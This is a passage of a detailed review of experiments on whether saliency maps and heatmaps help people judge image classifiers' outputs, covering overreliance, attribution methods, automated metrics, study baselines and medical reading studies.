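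Many participants also had poor viewing conditions. About 43 per cent used a mobile phone and only 3 per cent a diagnostic workstation, which is probably one reason unaided accuracy was little more than 50 per cent. The results are better evidence of how people react to an unexplained heatmap than of how accurately radiographers would work with one in a hospital.

### Finding, grading and naming a disease

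The kind of medical task seems to matter, but it does not fully explain when maps help. Maps helped Senoner and colleagues' radiologists detect lesions, but heatmaps did not help the radiographers and students in another study, who also had a detection task. The two studies differed in other ways, above all in how often the AI was right, which was on 90 per cent of the images in one and 57 per cent in the other. The radiologists also saw the AI's score together with the map.

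In the retinopathy study, the heatmap's small added benefit was larger for naming the exact grade than for recognising moderate or worse disease. One would expect the opposite if maps helped only with detection. A possible reason is that the exact grade can depend on a small, easily overlooked sign, so grading may involve searching for it. The model's scores had also already raised recognition of moderate or worse disease to nearly 90 per cent, which left less room for improvement.

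Choosing between pneumonia, heart failure and COPD is a different problem. Clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues also had information about the patient's symptoms, which a highlight on an image can't explain. And the X-ray may be ambiguous, since both pneumonia and heart failure can cloud parts of the lung. Most clinicians would see the cloudiness without a highlight, and the highlight doesn't show which disease caused it.

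## When do saliency maps do harm?

Heatmaps made clinicians less accurate on healthy retinas and on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Saliency maps did some kind of harm in about three in ten of the studies in Müller's review that had a no-explanation baseline. The maps can lead people to accept a wrong answer from the AI, reject a right one, report something that isn't there, overlook what the map leaves out, or take longer. Accepting wrong answers is especially worrying because explanations are supposed to help people catch an AI's mistakes.

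### Believing wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how readily people believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. Its 19 studies each had 50 crowdworkers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The images were photographs of 200 bird species and everyday pictures from ImageNet.

Two of the four methods the researchers tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that collects evidence from small regions of the image, draws one heatmap per class and chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the image to small patches from training images. The researchers tested these two only on birds.

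In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. Everyone first saw example explanations for one correct and one incorrect prediction. The table shows the results for the heatmaps.

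| | Birds: Grad-CAM | Birds: BagNet | ImageNet: Grad-CAM | ImageNet: BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Correct class picked from four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Correct class picked from four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |

With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people believed 67.2 per cent of the wrong predictions, five points less than for the correct ones. That gap could easily be due to chance with only 50 people. People also believed most of the wrong predictions with the prototype methods, 53.6 per cent for ProtoPNet and 62.8 per cent for ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because people who receive an explanation tend to believe the prediction.

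The distinction task shows that the maps do contain some information. When the model had classified a bird correctly, people picked the right class from four Grad-CAM maps 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the model was wrong, they did no better than guessing. Outside an experiment, users don't know in advance which predictions are wrong, so maps that help only with correct predictions don't alert them to errors.

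The participants also said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were, on average, at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, such as autonomous driving. If people acted on these answers, they would sometimes choose a less accurate model to get explanations that barely help them recognise its errors.

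*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to grade vague qualities on fine scales and for presenting prototype methods in a way that doesn't match how the models work. The criticism of the scales could apply to the confidence ratings in the agreement task, but it doesn't affect the distinction task, in which people only had to choose one of four options.

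An earlier experiment, reported in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), did show class names. Stock and Cisse made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs from 20 classes to mislead a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 77 to 8 per cent. Crowdworkers then judged whether the network's answer was relevant to the picture, seeing the whole picture in one round and only the eight superpixels that LIME rated most important in another. Agreement with the misled network rose from 22.0 per cent with the whole picture to 30.8 per cent with the superpixels. If at least four of five workers must agree, the published error rates imply a rise from about 17 to 23 per cent of the misclassified images.

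Müller counts this as a cost, but Stock and Cisse present it as a benefit, since an answer that people find relevant is less of a mistake to the user. Each interpretation fits some of the images. ImageNet photographs often show several things but have only one official label. In one picture, the superpixels drew attention to a tripod that was there, so agreeing was reasonable. In others, they removed the context and made "torch" or "honeycomb" seem plausible, although the whole picture didn't support those labels. The superpixels also hid most of the photograph, so the experiment can't show what a heatmap over the full picture would do.

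Müller also describes a 2023 experiment by Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada on whether people accept an AI's suggestions. Well-placed, easily interpreted maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. But this effect came from an extended type of saliency map. Müller lists a null effect for ordinary maps compared with no explanation.

### Rejecting right answers

A map can also make people doubt an answer they should accept. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 659 people to identify handwritten digits with an AI's help. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. Some digits were hard to read because they were missing strokes or looked like both a four and a nine.

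The researchers estimated how uncertain the network was about each digit by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. They thought explanations might indirectly reveal this uncertainty to users. But according to Müller, people who saw saliency maps agreed with the AI more when it was uncertain, and less when it was confident, than people who saw no explanation. The maps did not improve accuracy.

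One possible reason is that people look at the map most closely for information they lack, though this would need a separate test. When a digit is ambiguous, a highlighted stroke gives them a reason to accept the AI's interpretation. When the digit is clear, they don't need that reason, and a map that highlights only a fragment may look odd.

A saliency map can do more harm by making people reject an AI's right answers than by making them accept its wrong ones, because a good AI gives far more right answers. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 images. If a map raises the share of right answers that people reject by four percentage points, they make almost four extra mistakes, compared with one if it raises the share of wrong answers they accept by 20 points. Müller cites two studies of other automated aids, by Boskemper and colleagues (2022) and by Rieger and Manzey (2024), in which people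 caught some of the system's errors but added more by overruling its correct decisions.

### False alarms, omissions and lost time

The mistakes on healthy retinas were false alarms, and the misplaced boxes on chocolate moulds led to omissions. Müller attributes the worse moves in the chess experiment to maps that highlighted too few squares, which could leave out an important piece, or too many, which could give players too much to consider.

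Maps can also slow people down, as they did the sonar operators. The delay is usually small for a single image, but the genuine maps in the age-guessing trial added 0.7 seconds per photograph, which would amount to almost two hours over 10,000 photographs.

### How a map makes a wrong answer convincing

Suppose a network mistakes a song sparrow for a Lincoln's sparrow. Some of its feature maps respond to a streaked breast or a small beak, which both species have. These feature maps will probably have positive weights for both classes, so Grad-CAM highlights roughly the same parts of the bird for either species. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its strongest point is bright red, which hides any difference in overall strength between the two heatmaps.

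A saliency map doesn't show whether the network interpreted the highlighted features correctly. A person who sees the label "Lincoln's sparrow" and a map highlighting the streaks on the bird's breast may still conclude that the label is correct because the network used the right part of the image.

BagNet provides direct evidence that heatmaps for different answers can look alike. Its answer is always the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so people could in principle identify that answer by picking the reddest of four heatmaps. For birds, they succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, which is barely better than guessing.

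There is less evidence that people take a plausible map as a sign that the answer is correct. In Ray and colleagues' experiment on questions about pictures, people tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted a relevant region. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) found that showing heatmaps in a harder task reduced trust in the AI, but trust was higher when the heatmaps were easier to interpret. Müller cites an experiment with faces by Biessmann and Refiano (2019), which suggested that maps that are easier to use may make people more likely to repeat the AI's errors.

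Two other results fit this explanation less well. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and automatic scores of how well the heatmap located the object. In the age-guessing trial, maps that highlighted the wall behind a person did not significantly reduce agreement with the model. People may often follow the AI's answer whatever the map shows.

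Alternatively, the automatic scores may not measure what people notice. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) found that people's judgments of whether a map aligns with an object depend partly on how the map is drawn. An automatic score that uses only the underlying numbers does not account for the drawing style.

### Does it matter whether the AI is right?

Müller found that saliency maps help mostly when the AI's answer is wrong in AI-focused tasks, and mostly when it is right in image-focused tasks. The proposed reason is that a map has a different function in each. In an AI-focused task, it should help people notice that the AI is doing something wrong. In an image-focused task, it should direct them to the information they need to classify the image, which works only if the AI has found that information.

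The evidence Müller cites for image-focused tasks is thin. It consists of the retinopathy study, two teaching experiments and the leaf experiment, which appears in two papers. But Müller lists the leaf experiment as AI-focused, and in one of the teaching experiments the maps always explained the true class. Neither of these two experiments can show what happens when people see a map for a wrong answer.

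Other experiments provide a better test because they report results separately for right and wrong AI answers. The next table shows how many percentage points people's performance changed when maps were added to the AI-only baseline. In the prediction task, the baseline was instead the image and two possible labels, and the figures also include the effect of example images.

| Experiment | Task | AI right | AI wrong | Mean |
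|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Predict a network's answer | −6.4 | +11.5 | +2.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Grad-CAM | Judge labels of everyday objects | +3.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Grad-CAM | Judge dog breeds | +2.8 | −2.2 | +0.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Extremal Perturbation | Judge dog breeds | +3.9 | −9.2 | −2.7 |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Find lung lesions | +9.7 | −6.9 | +1.4 |
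| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | Find faulty circuit boards | +5.1 | +10.5 | +7.8 |

The first five rows fit Müller's pattern, although several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. There may be a simpler explanation than Müller's. The mean in the last column rises if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but stays near zero if they only trust the AI more or less. In the first five rows it changes by less than three points. The maps therefore seem mainly to have made people more sceptical when they predicted the network's answers and more trusting when they judged images with its help.

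Factory workers are the exception. They handled both the model's right and wrong answers better with maps, probably because they had a faultless board for comparison.

In AI-focused tasks, the main exceptions are cases in which maps did not help with wrong answers, including the foxes, the experiment on guessing a wrong label, and *HIVE*. Müller thinks these maps failed because they looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. A study by Giulivi and colleagues (2021) is another exception, because Müller lists its maps as helping people predict the AI's correct answers.

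How well the pattern holds also depends on how one classifies the tasks. Müller treats accepting or rejecting a prediction as AI-focused in Maehigashi and colleagues' experiment but as image-focused in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and acknowledges that the line between the two is thin. The agreement task in *HIVE* also counts as AI-focused. If it counted as image-focused, people's belief in wrong predictions would support the pattern instead of contradicting it.

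### How much of the overreliance comes from the map?

People also accept wrong answers without a map. In the dog-breed experiment, half of the labels on unaltered photographs were correct, but people who saw only the label and confidence score accepted 66.7 per cent of them. People accepted 69.1 per cent with Grad-CAM and 73.3 per cent with Extremal Perturbation.

People accepted 58.3 per cent of the wrong labels without a map, and Extremal Perturbation added only about nine points.

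*HIVE* does not allow this separation because it had no group without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to go on, so Kim and colleagues compared their results with guessing. People believed 67.2 per cent of wrong predictions about birds, which shows that the maps did not prevent overreliance, but not that they caused it. The same caution applies to Jabbour and colleagues' trial with a biased model.

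Two other findings of harm also lack the right comparison. The result for healthy retinas includes the effect of the model's grades as well as that of the maps, and Stock and Cisse hid most of the picture in one of their conditions.

The stronger evidence comes from four experiments that added only a map or highlight to what people saw. Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy on dog breeds, and people who saw five maps at once were worse at guessing a network's wrong label. Saliency maps led people to agree with the AI on digits it had misread. The largest effect came from misplaced boxes, which raised the share of missed chocolate faults by 25 percentage points in the harder experiment, but the experimenters had placed those boxes by hand. Saliency maps can therefore do harm themselves, but in most experiments that isolate their effect on overreliance, that effect is much smaller than the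 overreliance that exists without them.

### Can the harm be reduced?

People could not find the right answer when the model was wrong, even when they saw maps for several possible answers. Kim and colleagues designed this distinction task partly to stop people from settling on the first plausible answer. For ImageNet, the researchers also told people the true class of each image, which slightly lowered accuracy in most cases. They suggest that the class name may have led people to prefer maps that covered the object neatly, even if another map belonged to the right answer.

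Adding information that a map lacks may be more useful. Müller reports that maps worked better when combined with explanations of what the AI had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar example images. Giulivi and colleagues generated a picture of what the network had detected there and merged it into the original image. The merged image helped people more than an ordinary map when the AI's prediction was wrong. In the sparrow example, such a picture might show that the network had detected markings the bird doesn't have.

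Showing more than one map can also help, as Ray and colleagues found with their error maps. Shitole and colleagues (2021) arranged several maps in a tree that showed how the AI's confidence depended on different parts of the image. People identified the important regions more accurately with the tree than with a single map, but took longer. Müller warns that researchers often design such experiments to show off a new method, so the comparisons may not be neutral. Most of the experiments also measured overall performance instead of how often people accepted wrong answers.

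Showing less is another option. In *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada study ways to adapt how explanations appear, out of concern that too much explanation can overload people and lead them to trust the AI too much or too little. Telling people what the AI is for is not a reliable fix, because in the team's study of trust, this information raised or lowered trust depending on how difficult the task was and how people used the AI.

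A confidence score is simpler than any of these remedies. According to Müller, scores let people adjust their agreement to the AI's confidence, which saliency maps did not do in the experiment with digits. But a score alone doesn't prevent overreliance, since the people who accepted 58.3 per cent of the wrong dog labels could see one.

Berger and colleagues' tentative results suggest that outcome feedback could also help. People who learn which answers were wrong can see that a plausible map doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

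Most of the experiments on overreliance with saliency maps date from 2017 to 2023, and the radiography study published in 2025 used responses from 2021. These experiments mainly tested convolutional networks, so they don't show how people would respond to maps from newer models that make fewer or less obvious mistakes.

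## Does it matter which map is shown, on which images and to whom?

Researchers have put much of their effort into better attribution methods, assuming that better maps will be more useful. In 38 of the 68 studies in Müller's review, people worked with more than one version of a saliency map. Performance differed between the versions in 18 of these and did not differ in nine; the other 11 did not compare them. The differences were clearest when people saw only the part of the image that the map had selected. When people could see the whole image, the choice of method often made no difference.

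### When people see only the selected pixels

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, asked 62 crowdworkers whether faces looked angry or happy, and also let them answer "I don't know". Each person saw ten faces. The first picture of each face showed only the 5 per cent of pixels that an attribution method had ranked as most relevant to a network's answer, and the visible share rose to 60 per cent over ten pictures. The attribution methods were Gradient, LRP and Guided Backpropagation.

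Guided Backpropagation led to the highest accuracy and Gradient to the lowest. The gap was widest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible and disappeared above 45 per cent, when everyone recognised the expression. But Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced part of a trained network with random values, so the method may have selected pixels that show a face clearly, whatever the network had learned.

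Biessmann and Refiano also report that people repeated more of the network's errors with Guided Backpropagation, and they warn that intuitive explanations can mislead. This is weak evidence of overreliance, because people never saw the network's answers. People also chose "I don't know" less often with this method, so they had more chances to be wrong as well as right.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller and colleagues also varied the kind of image, using 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Participants read a label, saw 5 per cent of a photograph and decided whether the two matched. Grad-CAM or XRAI determined which part was visible. XRAI divides an image into regions of similar appearance and uses Integrated Gradients to rank them by relevance. For comparison,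 the researchers also used areas that other people had looked at while classifying the photographs or had outlined.

Twenty-four people took part in each of two experiments. In the first, a wrong label could be any of the other five classes, so people could often reject it by colour alone. In the second, a wrong label always came from the same kind of image, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table gives the error rates for the second experiment.

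| Visible part chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| What people drew around | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Participants made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on objects, but more than twice as many with XRAI as with Grad-CAM on indoor scenes. Both differences were statistically significant. On landscapes, XRAI led to significantly more errors than Grad-CAM in the first experiment (17.9 against 11.3 per cent) but not in the second.

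The areas each method selected may explain this. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse and its surroundings but left the more distinctive top hidden. XRAI tends to select areas with clear edges, so in indoor scenes it often picked a chair seat, a table leg or a dark computer screen. Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on a dining table, which make the room much easier to identify.

Thirty-two of the participants also rated how well each part depicted its class, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings showed the same reversal, with XRAI ahead of Grad-CAM on objects (8.6 to 6.7) but behind it on indoor scenes (4.5 to 7.2). Ratings are probably a better guide here than in the experiment with meals because the question closely matched the task.

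The experiment shows that a ranking of methods based on one kind of image may not hold for another. But it used only two classes of each kind, so it can't show that XRAI is generally better for objects.

### When the whole image is visible

Performance depends heavily on the attribution method in tasks where the method determines which parts of an image people see. But someone looking at the full photograph can recognise a dining room from its dishes even if the map highlights a table leg. Müller lists four publications in which performance did not depend on the attribution method, including the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on everyday objects and dog breeds.

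The method did matter in some tasks where people saw the whole image. Grad-CAM helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact, while Integrated Gradients did not, and people's ratings of faulty dog classifiers also depended on the method. This may be because people had to judge what the model used, which they cannot see in the photograph. The chess experiment is harder to explain this way, because players could see every piece but still did better with one method than with the others.

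Even in AI-focused tasks, no method was best throughout. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, for example, Grad-CAM was best only for huskies and wolves. The researchers suggest moving beyond refining attribution methods to explanations that give people a different kind of information.

Even large differences in map quality may also have little effect. In the age-guessing trial, maps from a deliberately faulty model did not make people significantly less accurate than genuine maps did. Müller cites similar results from Leemann and colleagues (2023) and from Maehigashi and colleagues. He suggests that other influences, such as how ambiguous the images are, vary so much that they hide a weak effect of map quality.

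### Why automated scores are a poor guide

Researchers never test most new attribution methods with people. They instead use automated scores, which are fast and inexpensive and measure either how faithful a map is to the model or how well it overlaps with an object.

A deletion score, one kind of fidelity score, measures how much the model depends on the highlighted areas. The computer removes patches of the image one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the model's score for the class after each step. If *x_k* is the image without its *k* most relevant patches and *f_c* is the model's score for class *c*, the average over *K* steps is

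$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_c(x_k)$$

A low value means that the model's confidence fell quickly, so the map had marked areas the model relied on. Researchers can also reverse the procedure by keeping only the most relevant areas and checking whether the model still recognises the image.

An overlap score compares the map with an area that a person has marked as the object. The pointing game, for example, compares the map's relevance values with a box around the object. Another common score, intersection over union, first turns the map into a mask *M* by applying a cut-off, then compares it with the object's area *O*:

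$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M \cup O|}$$

If the object covers 2,000 pixels, the mask covers 1,500 and they share 1,000, the score is 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4.

A high overlap does not show that a map is faithful, because a map that highlights the object looks right to people even if the network relies on something else (*AttributionLab*, 2023). A faithful map can also get a low overlap score, for example if a network recognises basketballs by the court and the map highlights the court. This map would be the most useful one for a developer looking for the fault.

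In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, overlap scores also had little relation to how accurately people judged labels. The highest correlation was 0.22, so overlap could account for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between images.

Fidelity scores have not been much better at predicting which maps help people. Biessmann and Refiano gave their network the same partly hidden faces that people saw. People's accuracy ranked the three methods consistently, but the network's did not, and Gradient, the worst method for people, was sometimes the best for the network. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), a later version of the work, states in its full title that the two kinds of measure "are not correlated", but it compares rankings and reports no correlation coefficient.

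The network in the experiment was also very weak. It classified about 59 per cent of the full set of angry and happy faces correctly, while always answering "happy" would have scored 61 per cent. A network this poor can hardly give a stable ranking of attribution methods, so the experiment is weak evidence against fidelity scores in general.

Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger network, trained to recognise 365 classes of scene. They gave it only 5 per cent of each photograph and counted how often the correct class was among its five most likely answers. For objects, the count was 10 of 20 photographs with XRAI and 6 with Grad-CAM. For landscapes, it was none with XRAI and 3 with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the images on which each method worked better were largely the same for people and for the network.

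The counts are too small to support this firmly, and the results for indoor scenes suggest the opposite. The network recognised none of these scenes from 5 per cent of the picture. When given a quarter or more, it did best with XRAI, the method people had the most trouble with on those scenes. Müller's later review cites the same experiments as evidence that fidelity scores and human results diverge.

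A more basic problem is that an area can score well on fidelity without being an explanation of the network at all, as the areas chosen by people did. When given the areas people had drawn around in 20 photographs of objects, the network classified 16 correctly, more than with either attribution method. Liu and colleagues (2023), whom Müller and colleagues cite, also found that maps of people's eye movements were more faithful to a network, by the usual measure, than maps from four attribution methods.

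The network did much worse with the areas people had looked at, recognising only 7 of the 20 objects, although people did about equally well with both kinds of area. The two kinds overlapped considerably, but the looked-at areas were scattered blobs. Müller and colleagues suspect that this fragmentation made the objects harder for the network to recognise. If they are right, a fidelity score depends partly on the shape of the visible area, and people can easily ignore that shape.

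Lu and colleagues (2021) also found that results from people did not match the automated fidelity scores. In their experiment, people recognised images more easily from connected areas than from scattered pixels.

Even a perfect fidelity score doesn't show whether a map will help with a particular task, because a faithful map is no help to someone who already knows where to look. Colin and colleagues found that similarity between the classes predicted usefulness better than fidelity did.

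### How the map is drawn

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger showed people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or on/off masks and asked whether each map was well aligned with an object in the picture. The form affected people's answers, even though all three can be drawn from the same relevance values. People evidently used the gradations in heatmaps and contours, which a mask leaves out.

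Participants were also more willing to call a map aligned if it extended past the object's edges than if it covered too little of the object. Intersection over union does not make this distinction. For an object of 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers the whole object plus 1,000 pixels of background scores 0.5, and so does a mask that covers half the object and no background. People would probably judge the first more favourably.

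Participants were more likely to judge a map aligned if most of its values were very high or very low than if many were in between. A designer could therefore make a map look more convincing by increasing its contrast, without changing what it reveals about the model. But participants judged only alignment, so the results don't show whether any of these forms helps people detect errors or classify images.

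Müller reports that radiologists in a study by Famiglini and colleagues (2024) diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with fine-grained maps, which show details, than with coarse ones, which highlight broad areas. They were also more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with maps coloured red or blue depending on whether a fracture was present.

Only the more experienced radiologists benefited from the finer detail, and only the less experienced ones did better with the ordinary colours. Experts may be able to use small details that mean little to beginners, and a second meaning for colour may give beginners one more thing to interpret. These explanations are plausible but untested, and an effect that appears in only one group could also be due to chance.

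Müller thinks the way a map is displayed has little influence. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2021), people performed about equally well whether the map was shown as a heatmap or by blurring the less relevant parts of the picture.

### Who is looking at the map

In Müller's review, only Famiglini and colleagues' experiment examined the role of expertise in the subject of the images. Two others compared people with different knowledge of AI. Balayn and colleagues found that AI experts relied on saliency maps more than less experienced participants did when looking for faults in a model, though this doesn't show that the maps helped them more. The machine learning researchers tested by Nguyen and colleagues seemed to gain no more from maps than laypeople did, but there were only 11 of them.

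In experiments outside the review, non-radiologists gained at least as much as radiologists from correctly placed arrows, but students lost more than qualified radiographers from an unreliable AI's heatmaps on abnormal X-rays. These experiments also differed in how accurate the highlights were and what help people had in interpreting them, so they can't isolate the effect of expertise.

A proper test of whether maps help experts and novices differently needs experts and novices who each work with and without maps on the same images. To detect that experts gain five percentage points more than novices, a study with equal groups needs about four times as many people as it would to detect an average gain of five points. Radiologists and other specialists are hard to recruit in such numbers, which may be one reason few researchers have run such a test.

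### Maps compared with other explanations

Twenty-five studies in Müller's review compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. The ordinary maps did worse in 19 studies, did better in four, and had mixed or null results in two.

Many of the alternatives to maps were similar example images or typical cases of a class. According to Müller, these usually helped people more than maps did, including in working out which features a model used and detecting biases. When a model answered questions about pictures, people also learned more from seeing its answers to related questions than from a map.

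Other researchers adapted saliency maps for particular purposes, such as explaining object detectors or models that process faces. One version also showed how uncertain the relevance values were. All these maps outperformed the standard ones.

Maps combined with concepts have the most consistent record. People learn from the concept, such as stripes or a pointed ear, what the model recognised, and from the map where it was. The combination worked better than a standard map in all six publications that Müller lists, including the one in which Achtibat and colleagues added example images. This fits the idea that maps fail when people need to know more than the location. But these results do not show that the maps helped, because the concepts might have worked just as well alone.

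The count of 19 out of 25 probably overstates the weakness of saliency maps. Researchers ran many of these experiments to present a new method, so they could choose a task that suited it and had little reason to publish a comparison in which it did worse.

Researchers without a new method to promote have had more mixed results. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants did better with similar training images than with heatmaps on everyday objects, but not on dog breeds. In Cau and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, people did better with maps than with examples when the AI was wrong but confident. In Adebayo and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw saliency maps rated the faulty dog classifier below the sound one, but people who saw influential training images did not.

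### Adding text to a heatmap

A newer approach uses language models to explain in text what a map leaves out. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, write explanations for seven displays. In August 2026, 128 people recruited online saw each display with and without this text. They rated their understanding of how the model being explained worked and their trust in its prediction on five-point scales.

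The text raised average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but the gains were about the same in this group.

Six of the seven displays explained models that worked with text or tables. The seventh was a heatmap on an image of a circuit board, from the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues. It had the largest gain in understanding, at 0.53 points, but the differences between the displays could be due to chance.

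For the circuit board, the text explained the colours, described the highlighted area near a connector and recommended checking it for a missing or faulty component. It also cited that experiment's finding that heatmaps made inspectors more accurate. That finding gives even someone who doesn't understand the heatmap a reason to trust the prediction, so some of the added trust may not come from the explanation.

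Truss and colleagues also recorded how long people spent on each page, which did not change detectably, and how helpful they found the text. Nobody had to find a defect or decide whether the AI was right, so the results can't show whether the text would help people inspect circuit boards. Higher trust would be harmful if the AI were wrong. In the chocolate experiments, a misplaced box led people to search the rest of the mould less thoroughly, and fluent text that pointed to the same wrong spot might strengthen that effect.

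## How do the baseline and the design shape the result?

An explanation can look very useful or barely useful, depending on what researchers compare it with. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged fat content correctly 46 per cent of the time without AI, 68 per cent with the AI's answer alone and 74 per cent with the answer and an explanation. Without the AI-only group, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 percentage points, although 22 came from the AI's answer. These explanations were not saliency maps, but several studies of saliency maps lack an AI-only group.

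### Comparing maps with random pixels

The weakest baseline is chance. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,200 crowdworkers to name foods and animals in photographs that appeared gradually. People first saw 5 per cent of the pixels, starting with those an attribution method had ranked most relevant to a convolutional network, and saw more after each wrong answer or "I don't know". For comparison, the researchers also revealed pixels in random order.

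They plotted people's accuracy *a* against the visible share of the image *r* and computed the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})}{2}$$

A high value means that people recognised the picture early.

| Order in which pixels appeared | Foods | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
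| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Every method did better than random order, and the result is very stable. Lu and colleagues still obtained 0.647 for Grad-CAM and 0.337 for random order on the foods when they used only about 3 per cent of the answers.

The experiment had a large sample but a weak baseline. Random pixels are scattered, while Grad-CAM reveals connected areas, which Lu and colleagues think is probably why it did best. A connected patch from a random place or from the middle of the picture would have been a harder test. No group saw whole photographs, with or without a map. In the age-guessing trial, people did see the whole face, and Müller lists it as a case where genuine maps did no better than random ones.

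Müller found four publications, including *HIVE*, that compared people's performance with random guessing. In each one, people with saliency maps did no better than chance in at least one condition.

Müller nevertheless counts the experiment by Lu and colleagues and the two *HIVE* studies as showing a benefit. Excluding these three studies lowers the share with a benefit only slightly, from 26 of 47 (55 per cent) to 23 of 44 (52 per cent). For purely image-focused tasks, the share falls from 5 of 15 to 4 of 14.

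### Reading the same scans twice

Medical studies often compare the same doctors' performance with and without an AI's help. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images (X-ray cross-sections of the body), first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

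The heatmaps may have helped, but the radiologists had also seen every image before, which could have made them faster and more accurate. The heatmaps may also have revealed the model's answer, since a bright spot on a lung suggests the model found a tumour there. The model was right on 99.5 per cent of its test images, so radiologists who simply followed it would have improved almost as much.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 912 images came from only 24 patients. An accuracy of 96.7 per cent without the heatmaps corresponds to about 30 errors per radiologist. Each patient contributed 38 images, so one difficult patient could account for all of those errors.

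Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, used a different order. Six intensive care doctors looked for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. They recorded an unaided diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately viewed it again with a heatmap from a commercial program and gave a final diagnosis. The table shows the results separately for the three residents (doctors still in training) and the three specialists. Asterisks mark significant changes.

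| | Pneumothorax found: unaided | Pneumothorax found: with heatmap | Healthy side cleared: unaided | Healthy side cleared: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 46.8% | 57.3%* | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Specialists | 65.6% | 68.0% | 90.9% | 95.6%* |

On the full set of X-rays, the program alone found 61.0 per cent of the cases and cleared 94.3 per cent of the healthy sides. Both significant changes brought the doctors closer to these rates, as the residents found more cases and the specialists raised fewer false alarms. The same happened with large pneumothoraces, the ones most likely to need a chest tube. The program found 97.4 per cent of these, and the residents improved from 71.4 to 88.9 per cent. One would expect these changes if the doctors took the program's answer into account, whether or not seeing the location helped them.

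The study can't separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of showing the location, because this program displays a heatmap only when it detects something abnormal, so anyone who sees a heatmap also learns the answer. A condition with a plain message, such as "abnormality suspected on the left", would show what the location adds. Senoner and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving one group only the AI's score.

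Looking twice could also have affected the results. Doctors who know that help is coming may read the X-ray less carefully at first, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also be reluctant to change a diagnosis they have already recorded, which would hide part of the benefit. A second unaided reading would show how much doctors improve just by looking again. Researchers could also have half the doctors start with the heatmaps, and leave several weeks between readings so they forget the images.

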